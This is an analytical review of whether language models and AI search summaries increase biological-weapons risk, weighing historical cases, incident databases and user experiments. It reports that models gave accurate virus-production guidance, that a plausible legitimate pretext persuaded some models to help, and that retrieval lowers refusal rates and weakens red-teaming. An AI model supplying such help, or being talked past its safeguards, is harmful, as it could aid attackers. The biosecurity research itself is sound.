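*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, December 2025) contends that this history has made people complacent. It argues that safety assessments of language models underestimate the danger because they presume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge that a model cannot supply, and because their tests do not resemble what a motivated person would do.

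Brent and McKelvey argue that if tacit knowledge is what people cannot easily put into words, a piece of it stops being tacit once someone has written it down. They propose breaking the supposed barrier into separate abilities and asking whether a model could describe each one. Obtaining materials and carrying out procedures are among the "elements of success" they think a model can explain.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He worked alone and had no formal scientific training, but he carried out a series of complex chemical syntheses with information from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, describes how he chose between alternatives, dealt with practical constraints and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. He kept notes that were partly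 a laboratory record and partly a manual for sympathisers. Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to him because he seems to have taught himself the kind of practical skill that others say requires an apprenticeship.

They then claim, more boldly, that the operations Breivik described were easily more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses. If an untrained man could do the harder task from written sources, they reason, there is little reason to assume that an untrained person could not do the easier one. They also review past efforts to write down every step of producing a virus, which suggest to them that the knowledge can be conveyed in text.

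Finally, they talked with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus in the laboratory, a test case they consider applicable to others. According to the commentary, they also found that citing a plausible legitimate purpose could persuade models to help. They want better tests and limits on access to the most powerful models, although Brent and McKelvey warned in a June 2025 preprint that it may already be too late for better tests to make a difference.

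The argument about definitions improves on much of the debate. People often call a skill tacit when all they know is that the standard paper omits it. Somebody may have described it in a thesis, training video or student forum, and a model trained on these sources could pass it on. Such descriptions would cover much of the first category that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes from Collins, but not the second. We cannot tell from a definition how much of a given task belongs to each category.

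The conversations show less than the paper's title suggests. They test whether a model's text is correct, which is necessary for this kind of help, but not whether a novice would understand the text, notice a mistake at the bench or get a result. Testing that requires laboratory trials. The conversations also don't show how much of the same guidance an ordinary search would have found.

### From explosives to biology

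Breivik's case shows that an untrained person can sometimes carry out demanding laboratory work from written sources. Its implications for biology are less clear. The case does not contradict the views of Danzig and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on biology, since both would have expected written instructions to work better in chemistry. Aum also succeeded with a chemical weapon and failed with biological ones.

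The comparison of complexity also leaves out reliability. Suppose one process has 20 steps that each work 98% of the time, and another has 5 steps that each work 70% of the time. If the steps are independent, the long process succeeds in about 67% of attempts and the short one in about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a more complex task can be easier to complete. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about living material is mainly that it is unpredictable, and counting difficult operations does not answer that point.

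Persistence can make up for unreliable steps if the attempts are independent, there are enough materials and the person can recognise success. Under those conditions, someone with a 17% chance per attempt has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This could support Brent and McKelvey's argument. Aum was very persistent, but if it kept repeating the same underlying mistake, further attempts would not have helped much. Good advice might have helped Aum correct the mistake, if its members had listened.

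Breivik, who is cited as evidence that biological weapons are within an amateur's reach, wrote in favour of them but chose explosives for his own attack. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained a biological agent or the ability to make and use one. He may never have tried, so his case doesn't show that an amateur who tried would fail.

Brent and McKelvey also picked a successful case, Breivik. The man in the Justice Department's survey who nearly lost his arms had, like Breivik, written instructions and the will to use them. Breivik's case shows that such a person can succeed, but estimating how likely that is would require counting everyone who started with similar material, including those who gave up.

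Breivik managed without a language model, so the internet of the time was evidently enough for someone with his patience. Search summaries written by a model might have saved him time, but they would have made little difference to whether he succeeded. They could most help people who would have given up where he kept reading. There are probably more of these people, but they may also lack the persistence that the rest of the work requires, so one can't assume that they would have carried out similar attacks with a model's help.

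### How often attempts succeed

Binder and Ackerman (2021), in *Pick Your POICN*, complain that most research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism relies on theory or on a few famous cases. As an alternative, they offer the POICN database, which contains 517 events from 1990 to 2017. According to the project's own description, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, the database covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots", with more than 140 variables for each event.

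*Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents seek such weapons, counts 224 uses among the 517 events, or about 43%. A plot enters the database only if someone discovers and reports it, so 43% is not the chance that a person who wants such a weapon will get one. Someone who reads for a month, gets confused and loses interest does not appear in it. These early failures are the most relevant to search, because difficulty finding or understanding information would presumably show up there first.

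The count could also be too low if police or intelligence services stopped plots without disclosing them. "Use" does not imply harm either, since Aum's biological attacks were uses in the ordinary sense of the word but made nobody ill.

The totals combine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events, so they do not give separate success rates for chemistry and biology. Aum's two programmes turned out so differently that a combined rate could be badly misleading for both fields. The most feared kind of biological attack has too few cases to give a reliable rate. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread an airborne biological weapon or the anthrax bacterium: Aum's and the letters sent to US media and politicians in 2001.

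POICN is nevertheless better than what came before. START says that most older datasets treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to check whether an event had happened. A newer database, described by Binder (2025), contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024 and has a separate companion database for ordinary criminals. It has 76 more events than POICN, but this doesn't measure how much the threat has grown, because the two projects may not have used the same rules for inclusion. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warn against exaggerating the danger but think it will persist and might increase, partly because new technologies make weapons easier to acquire.

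The newer project also records the education and experience of every identifiable person who used or tried to use such a weapon. With enough cases, these records would allow a much better test of the tacit knowledge argument. If untrained people had succeeded about as often as trained people at comparable biological tasks, that would be strong evidence against the argument. If nearly all the successes had come from trained people, Breivik would look like an exception limited to chemistry. But a researcher would also need to know what each person had read and where they got stuck, and governments keep much of that secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential to prevent misuse.

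## The argument that summarising adds danger, premise by premise

Aum Shinrikyo, the state programmes and Breivik all worked without language models, so their histories can only hint at what a summary would have changed. Anyone who claims that summaries make misuse easier has to argue for it, and the argument needs five premises:

1. The information that an attacker needs is public, in pieces.
2. Finding the pieces, recognising the right ones, translating them into plain language and reconciling those that disagree is a real barrier.
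3. A system that summarises search results lowers this barrier.
4. The barrier stops some people who could do everything else.
5. Errors and safeguards do not cancel the gain.

If the five premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. This calculation slightly understates the argument's strength, because most of the premises are matters of degree. For example, searching takes some effort, and the dispute is over how many people that effort stops.

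### Whether the pieces are public

The argument that summaries add danger depends on the information already being online, because the more completely the web covers a subject, the more a summariser could do for someone who is bad at searching. People usually give the same premise, "it's all on the internet already", as a reason not to worry about language models.

Coverage is likely to be broad in biology. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that findings in the field are often incremental and build on earlier work that anyone can read. Funders increasingly require scientists to release their data, and universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. Because no clear line separates dangerous facts from harmless ones, researchers publish a great deal of dual-use information in the ordinary course of their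 work.

Lewis and colleagues also supply the best objection. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and each piece is less dangerous when more of the others are unknown. The hardest piece matters most, and it may be the tacit knowledge needed for a technique. If nobody has written that knowledge down, a reader with a perfect summary of everything else still can't complete the project.

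In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, distinguishes between kinds of this missing knowledge. He expects AI assistants to have little effect on bodily knowledge, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could put into words but rarely document well. "Communal" tacit knowledge comes from combining several areas of expertise. He thinks AI assistants could help with both.

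The argument that search summaries add danger is more plausible for communal knowledge, because its parts might all be published in the journals of different fields without anyone having combined them.

### Knowledge that nobody has assembled

In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago called this situation "undiscovered public knowledge". *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explained how it arises. One set of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C. Anyone who read both would suspect that A affects C. But if the two sets never cite each other, and no other paper cites them together, perhaps nobody has read both.

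Swanson's first example linked dietary fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder. Some papers reported that fish oil can make blood less viscous, and others reported abnormally viscous blood in people with Raynaud's. He suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and two years later medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show that it did. By 1996 he and Smalheiser had seven such examples, and other researchers had supported some of them with their own evidence.

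They expected there to be far more, because scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties, and the number of possible connections between specialties grows faster than the number of specialties. For example, 100 specialties make 4,950 pairs, while 200 make 19,900, and nobody can read across all of them.

This work is strong evidence that combining public facts is hard even for professional scientists, and that the result can be new to everyone. It is weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with a summary. Swanson and Smalheiser's software listed the words shared by the titles of two sets of papers. A person then had to decide which of those words meant anything, which Swanson and Smalheiser say takes a high level of subject expertise. They also presented each connection only as worth investigating, so somebody still had to test it. The seven published examples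 don't show how many promising connections led nowhere.

Most attackers, however, would not need to discover anything. They would only need to gather what specialists already know, which is easier than what Swanson did and closer to what an AI search summary does. Their main difficulty in combining information is not knowing where to look.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes this difficulty as "a vast search task", because there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to find the ones most likely to work. Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, in which specific details such as a blueprint are dangerous, from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without the details. He also argues that discussing an idea that is already public can do further harm, because pointing to a potent possibility can increase the risk, which he calls an attention hazard.

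Some historical evidence supports this. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. But similar warnings had the opposite effect on Aum's founder.

Attention hazards are a better reason for officials and journalists to be discreet than for anyone to worry about search summaries. Someone who types a question has already chosen a topic, and the summary mostly helps them find details faster. It would help them find a goal faster only if the system volunteered possibilities they had not asked about.

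### What secrecy law says about combined facts

Governments have long argued that harmless facts can become dangerous together. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's definition, in which pieces of information that have little or no use individually "can take on added significance" in combination. The US government mostly uses the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. After the September 11 attacks, one appeals court accepted it as a reason to withhold information about hundreds of detainees, and another as a reason to close immigration hearings to the press and public.

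Pozen argued that the mosaic theory is by its very nature prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios, which interviewed him when he was a law student about to publish an article on it. Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, and an agency that wants to withhold the fact can say that explaining how it fits with others would reveal the secret.

*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes between the theory as a statement about the world, which is uncontroversial, and the theory as an argument, which is how people usually use it. The same distinction applies to language models. Public facts about chemistry can certainly add up to something dangerous, but it doesn't follow that the facts in a particular summary do, or that a particular reader could not have combined them unaided. Court victories for the government do little to settle these questions, because judges defer heavily to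 agencies on national security and may never ask whether an adversary could really combine the facts.

The rules on classified documents are more precise. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a presidential order under which officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that deserves secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013) applies the same test under a later order. Under either order, a collection that reveals nothing new doesn't qualify, even if it saves the reader a month of work.

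*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on these rules that is nearly identical to a 1992 article, considers whether saving work should count. It first distinguishes two types of compilation. A clerk could produce the first type, such as a table of road distances between cities, by copying figures from maps. The second type, such as a technical handbook or a review article, requires an expert to select the reliable data or comment on its accuracy.

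The chapter argues that officials should not classify collections of the clerical type, because an adversary could make the same list. By its reasoning, if releasing each item does no damage, releasing any number of them does none either. It considers an exception for collections that took substantial effort to produce, and cites a Manhattan Project guideline of 15 person-years as a measure of "substantial". It rejects the exception on the grounds that effort without expertise adds nothing worth protecting.

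Critics of this view cite cases such as missile silos, where the location of one might be harmless but a list of all 500 should be secret. The chapter replies that nobody can say where the danger would begin, whether at 23 silos or at 499. That is a fair objection to a rule that officials have to apply consistently, but the full list can be dangerous even if there is no clear point at which the danger begins.

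Under the chapter's guidance, officials should assume that anyone who receives a piece of information is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related public material. This is the chapter's most important assumption for AI summaries. It makes sense if the adversary is a foreign intelligence service, which would gain almost nothing from a summary. A novice has neither the qualifications nor the familiarity, so the argument that compiling public facts is harmless fails for the people who might benefit most from having it done for them. The exception for effort, which the chapter rejects, is much closer to the idea of uplift.

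### What a summariser changes

An AI search summary that only gathers passages from the top ten pages does the clerk's job faster, but one that drops the unreliable pages, explains the vocabulary and points out where two sources conflict does part of the expert's job.

Sandbrink argues that language models, unlike search engines, can combine many sources and make complex material accessible to non-experts. He therefore expects them to bring existing capabilities for misuse within reach of more people. He expects specialised biological design tools, by contrast, mainly to increase the harm that skilled people could do. However, he wrote that many of the risks were still speculative, and that it was an open question whether the models of 2023 taught dual-use topics any better than a search engine.

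In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence at the end of 2024 and found it thin. They compared four early studies of whether language models help people gather information or plan an attack. The earliest suggested that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it did not compare models with the internet. RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail to show whether it was significant.

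Peppin and colleagues sum up all three comparisons as non-significant, but their own account of Anthropic's result doesn't support so firm a summary. The three studies also overlapped, since the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in each. They tested models that are now very old, and a non-significant result in a small trial doesn't rule out a real effect. Four of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models, although most of the others were at universities. Even so, the paper's description of the evidence at the time was mostly fair. People had widely repeated the prediction that models would beat search before anyone had confirmed it in a controlled comparison.

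They also quote a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. The conclusion may have been right, but the reason relies on the same test as *Propaganda or Science*, and every faithful summary passes it.

Sandbrink and Peppin's team agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Sandbrink asked for careful studies of how much models add to the internet, and Peppin's team asks for experiments with clear controls. Peppin's team also writes that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of harm, which it calls a future risk. The main difference is over what to assume until those studies are done. Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Lewis and colleagues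 take roughly the opposite view of information hazards. They argue that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

Neither default is evidence of whether summaries help. The most direct way to find out is to give some people summaries and others links on a harmless topic, then compare how well they do.

### Who the barrier stops

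Even if summaries make information much easier to assemble, they add danger only if difficulty with information was stopping someone who could manage everything else. Peppin and colleagues' criticism has held up best on this premise. They knew of no study connecting better information from a language model to success at the later steps.

They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. That figure does not measure how many people a summary would make more dangerous. Most people with those skills can presumably read the literature of their own field, so a summary would help them least. The relevant number is how many people could do the practical work but could not put the information together, and Peppin and colleagues do not estimate it.

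Lewis and colleagues explain why the risk of sharing easily discovered facts depends on the type of attacker. Sharing them adds little risk if society faces a few sophisticated adversaries, who already know the facts or will soon work them out. But publicising them can be risky when there are a large number of unsophisticated adversaries, since many would never have found the facts themselves. This supports the premise well, but only up to a point, because someone who cannot work out an easy fact will probably struggle with the harder steps too.

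A partial answer is that information can substitute for other resources. An amateur astronomer who learns to grind a mirror does not have to buy an expensive telescope, but still has to do the grinding. Similarly, a good summary might reduce the money or equipment a project needs, but it is less likely to reduce the need for practical skill.

The premise may best fit trained scientists working outside their own specialty, such as Aum's virologist, who was working with bacteria. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge such gaps. These people have practical ability but lack some of the relevant knowledge, and they are a much smaller group than the novices who are the main focus of public discussion.

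Chan and colleagues expect people who act alone to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while remaining limited by their expertise and the physical work. They think an organised group can turn better information into practical capacity by pooling its members' skills. But a group needs only one member who is good at searching. Suppose each person independently has a 50% chance of assembling the information by search and a 90% chance with summaries. For one person, summaries add 40 percentage points. In a group of four, the chance that at least one member succeeds by search is already about 94%, so summaries can add only about six points.

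### Errors and safeguards

A summary can contain false statements. Sandbrink noted in 2023 that made-up information might frustrate or mislead malicious users, though he expected such errors to disappear as developers improved their systems. Longer instructions are more likely to contain an error. If a task depends on ten statements and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct in only about 60% of summaries, and a beginner often can't tell which summaries those are.

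But the comparison has to include the errors in ordinary search results. Someone without a summary might rely on an 800-page manual by an amateur or a recipe from a stranger on a forum. A summary's errors cancel the gain only if they mislead readers at least as badly as the pages they would otherwise have trusted. Whether they do probably depends on the topic. A good model may well filter out an obviously bad manual but miss errors that run through the published literature, such as those alleged in the milk dispute.

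Safeguards could make a language model safer than a search engine in one respect. Unlike a search company, a chatbot's provider may see a long conversation that makes the user's purpose clear, and can then refuse to answer or close the account. Measuring how often this works would require providers' records of misuse.

The main objection is that someone refused by one provider can still use ordinary search, and may also have access to openly released models, whose developers can't enforce safeguards once the files are public. A refusal therefore tends to return the person to the baseline, and leaves them worse off than that only if they lose time, give up or come to the attention of the police.

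### An example with 1,000 people

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause harm, and 10 of them could do all the practical work. Suppose also that half of any group could assemble the information with ordinary search, and 90% could with summaries. Summaries would then raise the number of people with both the information and the practical ability from 5 to 9.

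The words "of any group" mean that the 10 capable people search no better than the other 990. Suppose instead that the training that made them capable also taught them to find and read scientific papers, so all 10 would have found everything by search. The count is then 10 with or without summaries.

Capable people may also be worse than average at searching. A technician may have years of practice at the bench but little experience with the research literature. If only 2 of the 10 could have managed by searching, and 9 could manage with summaries, the increase is larger than in the original case.

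| The 10 capable people | Succeed with search | Succeed with summaries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search as well as everyone else | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Would all find the information anyway | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Search worse than everyone else | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The increase equals the number of capable people multiplied by the difference between the share who succeed with summaries and the share who succeed with search. The other 990 people do not affect it, but they would make up most of the participants in almost any trial. All three rows are consistent with 500 of the 1,000 people being able to assemble the information by search and 900 with summaries. A trial that drew a representative sample of these people and graded only their written answers would show success rates of 50% with search and 90% with summaries in every row, whether summaries had added seven capable attackers or none.

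If a provider stops 30% of the 9 people in the top row, 6.3 remain on average, which is still more than the 5 who would have succeeded with search. The provider would have to stop about 44% of them to cancel the gain. Both figures assume that the people it stops give up. With the 30% rate, if those people return to ordinary search, and everyone who could succeed with search could also succeed with summaries, then about 1.5 of the 2.7 people stopped would succeed anyway, bringing the total to 7.8.

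The number of people who try may also change. Sandbrink worries that if AI assistants make a laboratory task seem more achievable, more people will attempt it. If the 1,000 became 1,100 with the same mix of abilities, the 9 would become 9.9 before any safeguards. This could raise the total even in the middle row, where summaries give no advantage to anyone who was already trying.

Leaving such newcomers aside, whether summaries add much danger depends mostly on whether practical skill and search skill go together. They probably do to a large extent, since a science degree teaches both, and Breivik's patience seems to have helped him with both reading and practical work. But Aum's virologist and the bench technician are plausible exceptions, and an estimate of the added danger would have to start from how many such people intend harm.

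## Experiments that separate summarising from searching

Researchers can use harmless topics to study how much a summary helps someone who searches badly, because this is partly a question about reading. Several have given some people links and others an answer from a language model, then compared the results. Other researchers have given documents to language models and examined the output. Neither type of experiment involved anyone with bad intentions, and most human participants were paid volunteers with little at stake.

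### The same facts as links and as a summary

The cleanest test of summarising so far involved advice on planting a vegetable garden. It was the first of seven experiments, with 10,462 participants in total, that Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). They asked 1,104 people to imagine that a friend wanted this advice. One group researched the subject with Google and the other with ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote advice for the friend.

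A difference between these groups could have arisen because ChatGPT showed people less varied information. Melumad and Yun therefore ran a second experiment with 1,979 people, who could type only one query. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, everyone received the same results whatever they typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. In a third experiment, on healthy living, both groups used Google, but one saw ordinary results and the other saw an AI Overview.

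Model summaries gave worse results than web search in each comparison. Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that people who used a model felt they had learned less, put less effort into their advice and wrote shorter, more generic texts with fewer facts, even when both groups had seen identical facts. The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how its writers had done their research. These readers found the advice based on model answers less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

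Melumad and Yun infer that models may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. Their experiments measured how people felt, how long they spent and what they wrote to an imaginary friend, but didn't test whether anyone could carry out a task such as planting a garden. The inference would be reassuring if it held for laboratory work, because misuse depends on doing things, but a short, generic text may be poor advice and still contain the steps that matter.

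Part of the effect may also come from people stopping early. Those who read summaries spent less time learning, and their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Somebody planning a crime has more reason to keep reading. However, Hedrih reports that the results held in later experiments on topics of high personal relevance, which is some evidence against this explanation. Melumad describes an experiment in which a modified ChatGPT supplied live web links with its answers. Once participants had read the answer, they showed little interest in the links, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people using ordinary Google.

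The bigger limit for dual-use information is that the second experiment removed the hardest parts of searching. Melumad and Yun supplied the pages, so neither group had to find any, and websites about vegetable gardens are written for beginners and rarely need translating into plain language. The only work left was combining several easy texts, which apparently benefits the reader. A novice who opens five virology papers may understand none of them, and so would lose no depth of understanding by reading a summary instead. The finding probably applies best to people who could have read the original pages, such as scientists in a neighbouring field.

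Other researchers have seen a similar pattern. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which people did online research with either a search engine or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, and the search engine users seemed to engage more deeply with the subject.

### Faster answers and unchecked mistakes

Depth matters less when a question has one right answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between two cars. Each person made five such choices, and the correct answer was always the car with more cargo space for its length. One group had a search engine that returned links, and the other had a tool that answered in prose.

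For the last choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the tool usually got wrong because it mixed up the figures with the rear seats up and folded down.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |

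The model users worked about twice as fast. Their three-point lead on the easy choices was well within what chance could produce, but their 46-point deficit on the last one was not. Even if the lead were real, a rough calculation suggests that the model would lower a person's overall accuracy if more than about 6% of their questions were of the kind it got wrong.

Both groups rated their tool as about equally reliable, although more than half of the model users had just chosen the wrong car. Of the 51 people in that group, 30 asked a single question on the last task, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and accepted it. Another 11 asked four or more questions, and all of them chose correctly. Most of the 23 had pasted in the instructions, while those who got a correct answer from one question tended to have phrased the question in their own words. People chose how many questions to ask, so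 those who asked more may have differed in other ways. Still, some people got much better results than others from the same tool, which suggests that a language model does not remove the need to be good at searching.

In a second experiment, all 120 new participants used a model, but some saw red highlighting on figures the model had produced with low confidence. On the difficult choice, 26% of participants were correct without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% when confident figures were also marked in green. People were evidently willing to check an answer when something prompted them to.

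This study shows less about summaries than its title suggests, because the tool did not read any web pages. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered from what it had learned in training. The two groups therefore saw different facts from different sources, and the experiment compares search with a model's recall. A current system that reads the manufacturer's page would probably get the cargo space right. The finding more likely to last is that people accept a fluent answer that contains no sign of error.

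Both results matter for someone trying to make a weapon. A correct number for the wrong situation, like the error about the seats, is easy to miss and could ruin months of work. Unlike the car buyers, who never learned that they were wrong, a weapon maker would get some warning from a failed experiment, although Aum Shinrikyo ignored such warnings.

Summaries save time, but the saving may not matter much. If reading takes up a tenth of a project, reading twice as fast shortens the project by only a twentieth. The saving could matter more for someone who would otherwise have lost patience in the first week.

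### Models that know the answer, and users who don't get it

The largest gap between what a model can answer and what its users learn from it comes from a medical study. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read a description of someone falling ill, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

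When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of doing so (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate a little under half, given that about a third of model users succeeded. All four groups performed about the same when choosing what to do next, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

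In the transcripts, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. That is well below the 94.9% they reached when tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Even when a conversation contained a relevant condition, users included one in their final answer at most about half the time.

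Users were also bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. On average the models proposed 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they improved the selection only slightly. An untrained person who asks a model about biology must also choose among plausible suggestions, usually with less experience to draw on than someone asking about an illness, since most people have been ill.

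That difference between the subjects also weakens the comparison. Bean's control group could draw on a lifetime of minor illnesses and on health websites written for the public. A search-only group working on a dual-use task would have neither advantage, so it might do much worse, and a model might then look more useful. The participants also had one short exercise and nothing to gain from persisting. The three models date from 2024 and could already identify the right answer 94.9% of the time, so newer ones can hardly improve much on that, but they may be better at asking for missing details.

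This study also did not hold the facts constant, and most of the interaction was advice. But Bean and colleagues chose Command R+ to represent models that add internet search to their answers, so its users were the closest group to people using AI search summaries. The Command R+ users did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and did worse at naming medical conditions.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated users scored better than the real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of people. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how real users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of its users identified. A safety test that grades a model's knowledge of biology, or has another model play the novice, could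 therefore overstate what a real novice would achieve.

Outside experiments, people rarely use only one tool. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked web users and found that after they started using language models, they visited more different websites each week and, for a short time, used traditional search more. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a way to combine the two, in which a student asks a model to clarify the problem and suggest keywords, then checks the facts with a search engine. Checking would protect people from some of the unchecked errors in the car experiment, and the suggested keywords would help beginners who do not know which words to search for. None of these experiments measured that second problem.

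### Summarising without prior knowledge

An experiment that separates summarising from recall would need a model with good reading comprehension but no training on the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to build such a model, although the aim was to make openly released models safer.

The researchers trained a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained other versions without documents that might teach hazardous biology. Their strongest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The filtered models lacked much of the hazardous knowledge that the unfiltered model had learned, but they could still use such material when the researchers supplied it with the question.

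Someone who has never studied law can find the notice period in an unfamiliar contract, but may not realise that the clause is invalid. A filtered model might likewise be able to gather and rephrase what pages contain, but be worse at noticing when a page is wrong and deciding what to trust. Whether this happens would depend on how much that judgement relies on knowledge of the subject rather than on general signs of quality, such as who published the page.

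For AI search, this result means that removing hazardous material from training does little by itself if the system can fetch the same material from the web. A provider would also have to control which pages the model retrieves or what it writes about them. *Deep Ignorance* therefore treats filtering as one of several layers of protection, and some of its models combine filtering with safeguards added after training.

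The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a model can process hazardous biology it was not trained on. It does not show that a person would gain anything, because the researchers had already found the right passages, and anyone who had them could also have read them. Any help to a novice would come from the model's explanation, but the experiment measured only the model's answers and did not test whether a reader understood more.

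### How retrieval changes refusals

Two papers from 2025 found problems with the idea that safeguards work at least as well in AI search as in an ordinary chatbot. The idea is plausible because a retrieved page usually comes from a named publisher, and the model only has to report what the page contains.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared five language models with and without access to Wikipedia or the wider web. On four standard sets of test questions, two about social bias and two about harmful requests, the models refused less often when they could retrieve pages. "Uncensored" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse, generally refused least on the harmful requests, but the models with retrieval came close and sometimes matched them. An instruction to behave safely restored some refusals, but usually not all.

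The researchers suspect the cause is how such systems phrase their tasks. Instructions to search, fetch and summarise focus the model on completing the task and make it less likely to consider whether the task is acceptable. A human assistant told to condense a stack of articles by noon might also think less about why someone wants them. If so, summarising may weaken safeguards even when the pages themselves are harmless.

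In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) examined both what models write and the pages they draw on. They compared eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind Google's AI answers, and found that retrieval can make a model less safe. Even a safe model working from safe documents could produce unsafe text.

The argument that a summary can add nothing to its sources therefore holds only for faithful summaries. A model may add details or connect statements that no source connected, and a provider that screens only the pages will miss these additions. An and colleagues also found that some standard methods of red teaming, in which testers try to get unsafe output, worked less well on systems with retrieval. Developers who rely on tests designed for chatbots without retrieval may overlook problems that retrieval causes.

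Neither result gives a rate for chemistry or biology in a real product. Several of the models named in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* have only three to seven billion parameters, and large providers run extra filters and monitoring around their models. In general test sets, "harmful" also covers many things unrelated to weapons.

A fall in refusals is a poor measure of danger. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which tests systems that add scientific tools and procedures to a language model, counts refusals using software that looks for their typical wording. A low rate therefore shows that the system turned down fewer requests outright, but the remaining answers may be useful, vague, evasive or wrong. In several of the paper's tests, fewer refusals did come with a large rise in harmful answers. It also found losses of safety both in systems that had become better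 at difficult science questions and in systems that had become worse, so a developer cannot assume that a system is safe because its scientific ability has not improved.

The retrieval studies mainly concern whether a malicious user can get an answer. They suggest that an AI search system might answer some requests that the same model would refuse as a chatbot. Measuring whether the answer is more useful than the pages it came from is a separate task that requires human participants.

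### OpenAI's tests of deep research

Deep research systems summarise more than any other widely used product, so testing them in biology should be informative. Before releasing its own in February 2025, OpenAI rated it "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, on a scale from low to critical. Company policy allowed release only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI judged that the system could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and, based on several tests, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

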